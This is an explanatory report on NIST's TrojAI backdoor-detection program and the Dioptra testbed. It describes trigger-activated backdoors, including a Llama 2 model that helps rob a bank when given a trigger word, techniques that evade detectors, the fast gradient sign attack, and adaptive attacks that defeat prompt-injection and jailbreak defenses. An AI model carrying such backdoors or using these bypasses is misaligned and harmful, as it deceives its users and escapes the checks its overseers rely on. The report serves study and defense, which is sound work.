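| June 2020 | Classified images of traffic signs | 1,200 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of a text | 2,664 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answered questions about a text | 840 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Located objects in a scene | 432 | 0.96 |
| December 2022 | Recognized malicious PDF files | 360 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Located objects, with more varied data | 486 | 0.93 |
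| July 2023 | Steered an agent across a grid | 714 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Recognized botnet traffic | 144 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | 24 | 1.00 |

The triggers also changed. The first were colored polygons on a sign. Later ones worked only on a certain class of sign, in a certain place or in a certain color, and some were filters that tinted the whole picture, so there was no patch to find. In object detection, a patch on one zebra could make the model miss that zebra but still find the others. In a navigation task, the agent normally avoided squares of lava but headed into them after seeing five arranged in a cross, a pattern that could also occur by chance in the ordinary game.

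Kulp-McDowall, who worked on the program for IARPA, announced that the models in the third round had gone through different kinds of adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool. The aim was to see how this affected detection. In later rounds, NIST published fewer models for training detectors, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

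### Reading the weights

Detection relied mostly on two families of methods. **Weight analysis** examines only a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, without running the model. ICSI's detector computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest, smallest and average weight, and measures of the layer's overall structure. ICSI then trained an ordinary classifier on these features from NIST's labeled models to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

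This worked very well on small models. ICSI's detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on the PDF and Android malware rounds and on the first navigation round, and it processed all the PDF models in about ten minutes. It did much worse on the varied object detection round, at 0.75, and on botnet traffic, at 0.72. ICSI also found that with the same data and type of trigger, detection got worse as the models got bigger. A large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, which are harder to spot than the larger changes a small model needs. ICSI cautioned that the classifier also needs more examples for larger models, because they give it more statistics to learn from, and that this could explain part of the drop.

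Detection also depends on how a model was trained. If NIST added a backdoor to an existing public model, a detector could subtract the original weights and examine the difference. But if NIST trained each model from a random start, the same neuron could end up in a different position each time, so comparing weights one by one made little sense. One team sorted the weights in each layer by size to get around this. On traffic sign models from another contest, all trained from random starts, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. On a TrojAI round built from existing models, it lowered the AUC for one type of network from 1.0 to 0.80, because sorting discards useful information about position.

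### Working backwards to the trigger

**Trigger inversion** tries to reconstruct the trigger. For the traffic sign model, it would go roughly like this:

1. Take some clean pictures of stop signs and add the same faint patch to all of them.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's answer.
3. Adjust the patch a little in the direction of "speed limit sign", and repeat until the model gives that answer for nearly all the pictures.
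4. Do the same for other pairs of signs, and compare the patches. If a very small patch is enough for one pair while the others need large ones, the model probably has a backdoor.

The last step makes the method slow, since 20 kinds of sign give 380 ordered pairs to check. Purdue's group cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older scanners by concentrating on the classes whose patches were shrinking fastest. For object detection, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. The group built a scanner that needed a few hundred seconds.

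Text posed another problem because a word cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel can. Purdue's team treated the unknown trigger word as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and adjusted the proportions until a few likely words stood out.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds. Their results support this, at least for Purdue's detectors, which had AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00 in all 12 rounds the final report lists for them. Indiana's AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 over eight rounds, so performance depended a good deal on how a team implemented trigger inversion.

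False alarms were a persistent problem. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a patch that exploits the shortcut looks much like a planted trigger. The program called these "natural trojans". Purdue's group reduced false alarms by checking whether a suspected trigger only imitated the normal differences between two classes. This check improved the accuracy of one older scanner by 17% to 41%. An attacker could also exploit a natural trojan, so a buyer might still want to know about it, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

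### Do detectors work on models they were not built for?

After the first round, several teams also met the program's target on the holdout models, according to *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a notice to participants. NIST later examined several teams' entries to the fourth round and again found no sign that they had fitted their detectors to the hidden test models, although some did much better on the published training models than on the hidden ones.

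Getting a detector to work on another round's models was harder, even when the task was the same. NIST ran the entries from each of the second, third and fourth rounds, all on image classification, on the models from the other two. One team's third-round detectors did well on third-round models but poorly on those from the other rounds. Purdue's group, working with Rutgers, improved with time. Its second-round detectors did badly on fourth-round models, but some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably on the third.

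The two object detection rounds offer the clearest comparison between methods. The August 2022 round used two model architectures and a single dataset, and a detector that drew a simple dividing line between the weights of clean and backdoored models reached an AUC of 0.96. In the February 2023 round, which mixed several architectures and datasets, seven versions of the same detector scored between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than chance. Purdue's trigger inversion fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. Because the datasets and triggers changed along with the architectures, it is impossible to tell how much of the first detector's drop came from the architectures alone.

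SRI tried to build weight detectors for any architecture by making them ignore the order of neurons and layers. Their AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 and were rarely the best. SRI had more success with navigation agents, where it measured how strongly each part of the agent's view affected its next move. A detector developed on the first lava game had an AUC of 0.98 on the randomized version without any tuning, but these were two versions of one game. Moving from images to text took each team a lot of new work. NIST warned on the leaderboard site that its cross-entropy scores held only for the specific dataset.

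### Large language models

One backdoored Llama 2 model refused to help a user rob a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when the request included the word "CalatheaOrnata". In the April 2024 round, detectors from Purdue and SRI both had a perfect AUC on broadly similar models.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the round had only 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, a single clean model ranked above all six would have cut the AUC to 0.83. The backdoors were also easy to spot, because NIST had trained the models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase as soon as it got the word "mercury". The fixed response had the same weakness, which Purdue's detector used. It tried every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the possible first word of the response and checked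 whether the model then continued with one particular text, almost regardless of the prompt. In the group's own test on 125 language models, including the 12 from TrojAI, the detector averaged an AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods.

NIST then made the backdoors subtler. In models for a later round, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the response varied. The model answered the question correctly and then shifted to an advertisement for a made-up product, often one related to the question. It also generated advertisements that were not in its training data, so a detector could no longer look for one fixed text.

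Removing backdoors from language models was harder still. NIST scored repairs by **fidelity**, the share of the trigger's success that a repair removes multiplied by the share of the model's accuracy that it keeps. If a trigger worked 90% of the time before the repair and 30% after, while accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, fidelity would be 2/3 × 0.95, or 0.63. SRI reached 0.94 on image classifiers. On language models, the best entry on the leaderboard in December 2024 scored 0.52, not far above the 0.45 of the example code NIST gave the teams, and the triggers still worked about two times in three. The program concluded that language models remain an unsolved security problem, which fits these repair results much better than it fits the perfect AUC.

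### Would a real attacker hide a backdoor better?

NIST and its partners planted every backdoor in TrojAI, and they had no reason to make them as hard to find as possible. In the program's own experiments, detection depended on how the backdoor was planted. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tested whether a simple measurement inside a language model could show when a backdoor was active. The average AUC was 0.998 when training had always put the attacker's text directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later in the response. Researchers in the program also devised a way of planting backdoors that gets past trigger inversion. They had found that inversion works because a backdoored model's output often changes only slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, and their technique alters that rate of change. Detectors that analyze a model's weights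 are usually trained on labeled examples of backdoored models, which no real attacker would supply.

The organizers reply in part that they made the contest harder as it went on. They trained models from scratch where they could, because backdoors in those models were harder to catch with weight detectors, and they chose triggers that could occur naturally. They also had little choice about planting the backdoors, since scoring a contest requires known answers and there was no collection of real cases to use. When members of the program ran their detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. That is mildly reassuring, but the result would have been the same if a backdoor had been hidden well enough to escape the detectors.

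The reply does not cover an **adaptive attack**, which is designed with knowledge of the defense it has to beat. A real attacker could download the published detectors and keep changing a backdoor until none of them detected it. A separate competition in 2022, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, included a track for "evasive trojans", in which teams built backdoored models to get past detectors. TrojAI's leaderboard had no teams doing this, so its high scores probably overstate how well the detectors would do against someone who had studied them. The low scores are easier to trust, because a method that misses backdoors planted with little effort to hide them is unlikely to find better-hidden ones.

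## How Dioptra turns an attack on a model into a measurement

TrojAI dealt with one kind of attack, and NIST supplied the models. Dioptra lets people run many kinds of attack on their own models and measure how much worse the models perform. NIST built it because results from different research groups were hard to compare.

Comparing two published defenses fairly requires running both against the same attacks on the same data. *Motivation*, a page of NIST's Dioptra documentation, describes a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defenses, model architectures and datasets. Ten attacks, ten defenses, five architectures and four datasets give 2,000 combinations, too many to write a new program for each.

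*Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular testbed in which a researcher can replace the dataset, model, attack or defense and leave everything else alone. If two runs differ only in the defense, any difference in accuracy comes from the defense or from chance.

Users have to judge for themselves which of the 2,000 combinations matter. According to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022), NIST advises them to start from their assumptions about the threat and how they will deploy the model. They then pick the relevant attacks, build the experiments and choose metrics for the most serious risks. A hospital that feeds a model only pictures from its own scanners has little reason to test it against stickers on road signs, but may worry a lot about leaks of patient data. NIST also asks users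 to consider whether their product needs machine learning at all.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Users can choose among attacks only if the attacks have agreed names, which NIST began to collect in 2019. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) combined more than a dozen surveys of the field into one scheme. Tabassi worked at NIST and the other four authors at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government.

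NIST's 2019 draft report "A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning" classifies attacks by target, technique and the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker has only some samples of data or the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Test results should always be reported with the attacker's level of knowledge, because a model that withstands a black-box attack can fail badly once the attacker has its weights.

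The draft also covered defenses, such as data sanitization, which removes suspicious examples before training, and differential privacy, which limits how much a model's output can reveal about any one person's data. Tabassi and colleagues treated the consequences of an attack separately from the attacker's intentions because the consequences also depend on the defense. They did not estimate how likely each attack was or how much harm it would do, since they expected both to vary with the application.

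NIST withdrew this scheme on March 8, 2023, while it was still a draft, and opened a new draft for comment the same day (NIST, 2023). The agency approved the final version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), in January 2024. The current edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), followed in March 2025, with co-authors from the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart.

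The current edition separates predictive AI, such as a model that classifies images, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. Most of the attacks in it belong to four kinds:

| Kind of attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | Makes a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model itself | Adds mislabeled pictures to a training set |
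| Privacy | Uses the model to learn about its training data, or to copy the model | Finds out whether a certain patient's record was in the training data |
| Misuse | Gets a generative model around its owner's restrictions | Writes a prompt that makes a chatbot give forbidden instructions |

The backdoors that TrojAI's teams looked for count as poisoning. Misuse applies only to generative models, and the 2025 index lists evasion only for predictive models.

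Each attack in the index has a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, so two laboratories can check whether they mean the same attack. The index groups attacks by what the attacker wants to damage, and one attack can appear in several groups. Prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to make a generative model do something its owner did not intend, appears in four because it can stop a system from working, make its answers wrong, expose private data or enable misuse.

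A shared number does not fix how strong the attack is, so the two laboratories still have to agree on that.

### One step along the gradient

The **fast gradient sign method**, one of the simplest evasion attacks, has a single setting for its strength. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which documents an open collection of attacks, credits the method to Goodfellow and colleagues. An older attack, by Szegedy and colleagues, ran a separate search for every image to find the smallest change that would make the model give a chosen answer. The fast gradient sign method replaces that search with one step.

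Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $L(x)$ be the model's **loss**, a number that gets larger as the model gets further from the right answer. The attacker may change every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ and wants to make the loss as large as possible. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the pixels:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

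The derivative $\partial L/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the loss rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter. Each pixel has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can deal with the pixels one at a time. If the derivative is positive, the best choice is to raise the pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, and if it is negative, to lower it by $\varepsilon$. All the derivatives together form the gradient, $\nabla L$, and the attacked image is

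$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L)$$

where "sign" is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The size of a derivative doesn't affect the choice. Even a pixel that hardly matters is worth moving as far as the rules allow.

Take a classifier that multiplies four pixels by four weights and adds up the results. It answers "stop sign" if the total is above 0 and "speed limit" if it is below. For a picture of a stop sign, the loss rises as the total falls, so the attacker lowers pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$:

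| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Attacked value | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.12 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.40** | **−0.08** |

The original image has a **margin** of 0.4, which is how far its total lies on the correct side of 0. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1.6, so the attack reduces the margin by 0.3 × 1.6, or 0.48. This is more than the original margin, so the answer flips to "speed limit". At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the reduction would be only 0.32, and the classifier would still be right. The answer flips once $\varepsilon$ passes 0.4/1.6, or 0.25.

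Random noise of the same size does much less damage. If each of the four pixels moves up or down by 0.3, there are 16 possible combinations, and only the one the attacker chose flips the answer. In the other 15, at least one pixel moves in a direction that supports the correct answer.

Real images have many more pixels, which helps the attacker. With 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.05, the absolute weights add up to 39.2. Changing each pixel by 0.02, which a person would hardly notice, can then shift the weighted sum of the pixels by 0.78.

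For this classifier the calculation is exact. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one long step can miss the most damaging direction. Iterative attacks take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Tabassi and colleagues list them separately from single-step attacks. A model that withstands the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, has therefore passed an easy test. The attacker needs the gradient, which normally requires white-box access, although images made to fool one model sometimes fool another.

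To get a measurement, a tester attacks a whole test set and counts the correct answers. Suppose the four-pixel classifier gets five images right, with margins of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and no pixel reaches the limits of 0 and 1. Its accuracy is 100% without an attack, 80% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 60% at 0.3 and 40% at 0.4. A claim that a model is "60% accurate under attack" therefore means very little without the value of $\varepsilon$. A tutorial from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, runs the same kind of test on handwritten digits and includes $\varepsilon = 0$ as the baseline.

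### An experiment from start to finish

Dioptra does not have a button that attacks a model. Users write the attack as a Python function, or wrap one from an existing library, and Dioptra organizes the rest. In NIST's *Workflow Architecture*, the work has five steps:

1. Write functions in Python, for example one that trains a model, one that attacks images and one that measures accuracy.
2. Register the functions in a **plugin**, a container for code. Each registered function is called a task. The user declares what type of input the task needs and what type of output it returns.
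3. Connect the tasks in an **entrypoint**, which describes a complete workflow and lists the settings that can vary.
4. Create an experiment, which is a folder for related runs, and attach the entrypoint.
5. Run a **job**, which is one execution of the entrypoint with particular settings.

The connections in the third step go into a short text file in a format called YAML. For the traffic sign classifier, it could look like this:

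```yaml
rng:
  set_seed:
    seed: 1234
model:
  train:
    images: $training_images
  dependencies: [rng]
attacked_images:
  fast_gradient_sign:
    model: $model
    images: $test_images
    epsilon: $epsilon
accuracy_before:
  measure_accuracy:
    model: $model
    images: $test_images
accuracy_after:
  measure_accuracy:
    model: $model
    images: $attacked_images
```

Each block is one step. Its top line is a name for the result, the next line is the task to run, and the lines below are the inputs. A dollar sign marks a value taken from another step's result or from a setting that the user enters when starting the job. Because $\varepsilon$ is a setting here, the user can run the test at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 without editing the file.

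Dioptra works out the order of the steps from these references. In the example in NIST's *Task Graph*, the step that makes predictions with a defended model is listed before the step that produces the model, but Dioptra still runs them in the right order. It can't do this for a step whose result no other step uses, such as setting the random seed, so the file has to state that training depends on that step. If the user leaves that line out, training may start before the seed is set, and the next run may produce a slightly different model.

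Adding a defense takes a few more blocks. NIST's example uses **adversarial training**, in which the model is also trained on attacked images with their correct labels. HEART's *How to Create Defenses*, a guide to another open library for such tests, calls this the gold standard. The alternatives it covers include compressing each image as a JPEG before it reaches the model, which can blur the attacker's changes, and using a detector to find attacked images.

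For a fair comparison, the user has to run the attack again on the defended model. Its gradient differs from the original model's, so images designed to fool the original will be less effective against it and make the defense look better than it is. The full test then has four results. With invented figures, they might be:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on images attacked at ε = 0.1 |
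|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 31% |
| With adversarial training | 94% | 78% |

In this case the attack lowers the original model's accuracy by 66 percentage points. The defense recovers 47 of them but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 3 points. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the user expects an attack. To test JPEG compression instead, the user would replace one task and keep the data, the attack and the metric.

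At the end of a job, Dioptra can save results as **artifacts**, such as the trained model or the attacked images. NIST has separate plugins for saving and loading them. A user can train a model once, save it and load it into twenty later attack jobs, which saves time and ensures that every attack hits the same model.

### How the software runs a job

Users can control Dioptra through a web page or from their own Python programs. Both send requests to the same **REST API**, a set of web addresses through which programs can create, read, change or delete things such as plugins and jobs. A newcomer can set up a first experiment by filling in forms on the web page, while someone who wants to test hundreds of combinations can submit them all with a short Python loop.

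According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, the API then puts the job in a queue. A **worker**, a program that watches the queue, takes the job, runs its tasks and records the metrics and artifacts. Each worker runs in a Docker container, a package that holds a program together with the libraries it needs. Research code often works only with one particular version of a library, and the container spares users that problem.

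Dioptra runs only Python code and comes with a worker for each of two machine learning libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Both workers run on ordinary processors, and NIST also provides versions for graphics processors, which train neural networks much faster. Dioptra can run on a laptop or across several machines, so a laboratory can do the heavy calculations on its most powerful computers.

Before a job starts, Dioptra checks that each task will get the type of input it expects. Types can be simple, such as "integer" or "string", but users can also define their own and combine them into lists and other structures. If an attack returns a list of images but the next task needs a single number, the check fails before any training begins.

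The check uses only the declared types, not the data. NIST's *Declarative Experiment Description* points out that this is not enough to make an experiment correct. Many image files store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. If a user declares both kinds as "image", Dioptra will accept either, but an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 is almost a third of the 0-to-1 range and about a thousandth of the 0-to-255 range. On the larger scale, the model would seem to resist the attack almost perfectly. A user can prevent this by giving the two scales different type names, because Dioptra treats differently named types as distinct.

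### What the records add

A fixed random seed is often not enough to repeat an experiment. Suppose a researcher measures 31% accuracy under attack in March. In April, a colleague edits the attack to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, which makes it slightly weaker. In May, the researcher reruns the test with the same seed and gets 36%. Without a record of the edit, nobody can tell whether the model, the data or the attack changed.

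Dioptra keeps such a record, known as **provenance**. According to *Dioptra*, NIST's project description for version 1.1.0, the software automatically takes snapshots of plugins and other resources and tracks the full history of experiments and their inputs. In this example, the researcher could look up the March version of the attack and run it again.

The snapshots cover only what is inside Dioptra. A task can send questions to a model on another company's server, and if the company updates that model, rerunning the task will not reproduce the original answers.

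NIST's *Building a Multi-Step Workflow*, one of the tutorials, shows how useful the records can be, though probably not in the way NIST intended. It contains no model and no attack. The job draws 1,000 random numbers with a mean of −5 and a variance of 10, adds random noise that also has a variance of 10, and squares the results. NIST publishes the statistics that Dioptra logged after each step:

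| After this step | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the numbers | −5.15 | 3.09 | −17.33 | 4.70 |
| Adding noise | −5.30 | 6.18 | −29.66 | 14.39 |
| Squaring | 66.29 | 89.42 | 0.00 | 879.84 |

NIST comments that the noise increases the variance and leaves the mean stable. But the standard deviation doubled from 3.09 to 6.18, which is more than it should have grown if the noise was independent of the data. In that case the variances add, giving a total variance of about 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5.

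This happened because the YAML file sets the random seed to 0 for both the numbers and the noise. The generator therefore produced the same sequence twice, and the noise added to each number equaled that number's distance from −5. A number that started 2 below −5 moved down by another 2, and the lowest number, 12.33 below −5, ended up 24.66 below it.

This mistake does no harm in a tutorial, but in a real test it could make random noise look more damaging than it is, and a researcher who uses noise as the baseline would then underestimate the attack. Dioptra's type check could not have caught it, because 0 is a valid seed, and every rerun would repeat it. But an outsider can find the cause from the file and the log together, when they could only have suspected it from the statistics alone.

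### Releases from 2021 to 2026

NIST has developed Dioptra slowly and in the open, largely with MITRE. *Dioptra Test Platform*, NIST's official record of the 2024 release, lists 15 authors, 11 from MITRE and four from NIST.

| Date | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | First documentation | Described a testbed for comparing attacks and defenses |
| 2022 | Open-source pre-release | Opened the development of the code to the public |
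| July 26, 2024 | 1.0.0 | Added the web interface, user accounts and provenance tracking |
| By January 2026 | 1.0.1 | Minor update |
| February 19, 2026 | 1.1.0 | Added ready-made containers to download |

Version 1.0.0 was the biggest step. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that Dioptra had been an unfinished, early "alpha" version until then. The new web interface let people use Dioptra without writing a program for every request, and provenance tracking gave them the history described above.

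PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists January 17, 2026, as the date for both versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1. The two uploads came one second apart, so the developers were evidently adding versions they had already finished. Version 1.1.0 was still the latest on PyPI in late May 2026.

According to NIST, users of Dioptra 1.0.0 had to build all the containers themselves. In version 1.1.0, they can download the containers and get the software running with a few commands. This should matter most to small organizations without a specialist to set it up.

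NIST also changed how it describes the software. Version 1.0.0 was for "Machine Learning Security researchers", while 1.1.0 is a platform for assessing whether AI is trustworthy in general. Dioptra tracks "identified AI risks" in the older description, and both potential benefits and negative consequences in the newer one. Both descriptions list access controls as "coming soon", so an organization with confidential models should check what its users can see before several teams share an installation.

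The broader description reflects an ambition more than a finished set of tests. In a webinar announcement, the NCCoE, the NIST center that built Dioptra, wrote that Dioptra's immediate focus had been security and resilience, and that users could easily add measurements of other qualities. A bank could, for example, write a task that compares a model's error rates for different groups of customers. The bank would have to supply the method, and Dioptra would run it and keep the records.

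### Does Dioptra work with generative models?

Dioptra can run tests on language models, but NIST has done little of the preparation. Dioptra works with any model that Python code can reach, so a user could write one task that sends a language model 500 hostile prompts and another that counts how often it complies.

NIST first built Dioptra for image classifiers, though coverage of the 2024 release could suggest a broader purpose. ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models* reported that NIST had released Dioptra and new guidance to help developers deal with risks "stemming from generative AI and dual-use foundation models". That description fits the guidance better than the software.

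Version 1.1.0 still focuses mainly on predictive AI. Its documentation cites the 2025 taxonomy, which covers generative models at length, but it explains only evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, under the heading of predictive AI. The sample experiments are for vision and audio models. None of the guides listed in the contents of NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* is specifically about language models.

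NIST had some reason to start with predictive models. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that these still accounted for most industrial uses of AI. They are also easier to score. A picture of a stop sign has one correct label, so a few lines of code can measure accuracy before and after an attack. If a chatbot responds to a hostile prompt with a refusal followed by half of the forbidden instructions, someone has to decide whether the attack succeeded. The fast gradient sign method also doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, for the same reason that trigger inversion was harder on text in TrojAI. Anyone who wants to use Dioptra on a chatbot therefore has to provide the prompts, a rule for judging the answers and often a custom worker.

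## What a Dioptra result shows and who uses the software

When NIST released Dioptra in July 2024, it promised that users could learn "how often and under what circumstances the system would fail". A test can show this only for the attacks the tester runs. If a model classifies 78% of attacked images correctly, its true robustness is at most 78%, because a better attack might lower its accuracy to 40%.

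### Why the figure is an upper bound

**Robust accuracy** is the share of test images that a model gets right no matter how an attacker changes them within an agreed limit. For $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a classifier $c$ and a limit of $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel, it is

$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

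Checking every allowed change to an image is in general computationally intractable, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out, so testers run an attack that tries only some of them. If the attack fools the model on an image, that failure is proven, but if it doesn't, another attack still might. If a model can be fooled on eight of ten images and the attack finds only five of them, the tester will report a robust accuracy of 50% when the true figure is 20%.

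Running several attacks brings the figure closer to the truth, but it matters how the tester combines them. Suppose a model gets ten images right and three attacks then do this:

| Attack | Images fooled | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 70% |
| C | 3, 7 | 80% |
| Most damaging attack for each image | 1 to 7 | 30% |

Evaluators commonly report the result of the single most damaging attack, here 70%. A real attacker can pick a different attack for each image and fool the model on all but three. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called choosing the most effective attack for each image "attack bundling" and pointed out that with enough attacks, each fooling different images, the usual method can miss nearly all of the failures. A Dioptra user can bundle attacks by saving each attack's results and writing a task that compares them image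 by image.

A proof of robustness gives a lower bound instead. For the four-pixel classifier in the last section, arithmetic shows that no change of less than 0.25 per pixel can flip the answer, so the proof gives exactly the same bound as the attack. Some defenses for neural networks also come with proofs, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), they typically cover only the smallest of the changes a person would fail to notice, and they take a lot of computing. Most claims of robustness therefore still rest on failed attacks.

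An attack can fail because the defense is good or because the attack is bad. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a way to check the attack. The tester changes the defense so that it is certain to be vulnerable, then runs the same attack again. If the attack still finds nothing, its failure against the original defense is no evidence of robustness. According to DARPA (2021), Google Research has published a set of "test dummies" for practice, which are defenses that experts already know to be broken. Both methods try an attack on a defense with a known weakness, much as laboratories check their instruments against NIST reference materials with known properties.

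### How image defenses fell to adaptive attacks

Dioptra makes it easy to replace the defense and keep the attack the same. That comparison can be misleading, because a real attacker who learns of a new defense will change the attack too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say that such an adaptive attack has to come after the defense is complete, and compare it to a final exam on unseen test data. TrojAI kept its test models hidden for the same reason.

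In 2017, attackers broke ten methods of detecting altered images. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference in 2018, found that seven only made the gradient hard to use, and got past all seven of those.

Developers responded by testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all of them did so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen of the newer defenses they examined. Many developers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

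One of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network. This makes the output jump around when the image changes slightly, so the gradient at any one point is of little use to an attacker. The defense's developers had reported 50% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over many nearby points to find its general direction, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, lower than adversarial training alone would have achieved.

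Other defenses failed for different reasons. One was supposed to detect 71% of attacked images, but it detected none once attackers made their images match ordinary ones on the properties it checked. Another gave partly random answers and misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defense misclassified it. Testing each image only once would greatly underestimate that problem.

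Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses. One group did not reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked. The paper did not call the underlying ideas worthless. Its main conclusion was that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own attack. If that is right, a skilled attacker still has to design each adaptive attack, which Dioptra can then store and repeat.

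Adversarial training has held up better than most defenses, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, works less well for large models and does not protect against attack types not used in training.

### Language model defenses in 2025 and 2026

Research on language models has repeated much of this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules). Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The research team, which included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

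The defenses were of four kinds:

- Some add instructions that remind the model of its real task. Fixed attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these, and adaptive attacks more than 95%.
- Others train the model on known attacks. For one of them, MetaSecAlign, success rose from 2% to 96%.
- Separate detectors try to recognize hostile text before or after it reaches the model. The most resistant of the four tested still let 71% of adaptive attacks succeed.
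- The last kind relies on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Against one such defense, MELON, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of its design and 95% with it.

The automated attacks all work in a loop. A program submits a text to the system and uses the response to improve the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selection of the tests, the people as a group beat the defense every time, while the automated search beat it 69% of the time. The result suggests that automated tests alone miss weaknesses, although hundreds of people have an obvious advantage over one program.

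The attackers in these tests had a great deal of computing power and, when attacking detectors, access to the detector's confidence scores, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often a casual attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The rates also can't be used to rank the defenses, because each defense had a different test.

Carlini and Tramèr worked on both the 2020 and the 2025 study, so similar results from other groups are useful. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts that Zhan and colleagues broke eight defenses against prompt injection in 2025, each with a success rate above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack on each of several defenses. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate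 was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These increases are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, but a test with only fixed attacks would still have understated the average success rate on the Qwen model by about half.

Defenses outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker built from a language model, which revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were a random sample of all possible ones, the true leak rate would almost certainly be below 0.03%. But an attacker with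 a new idea could succeed more often, so the system may be less safe than this result suggests.

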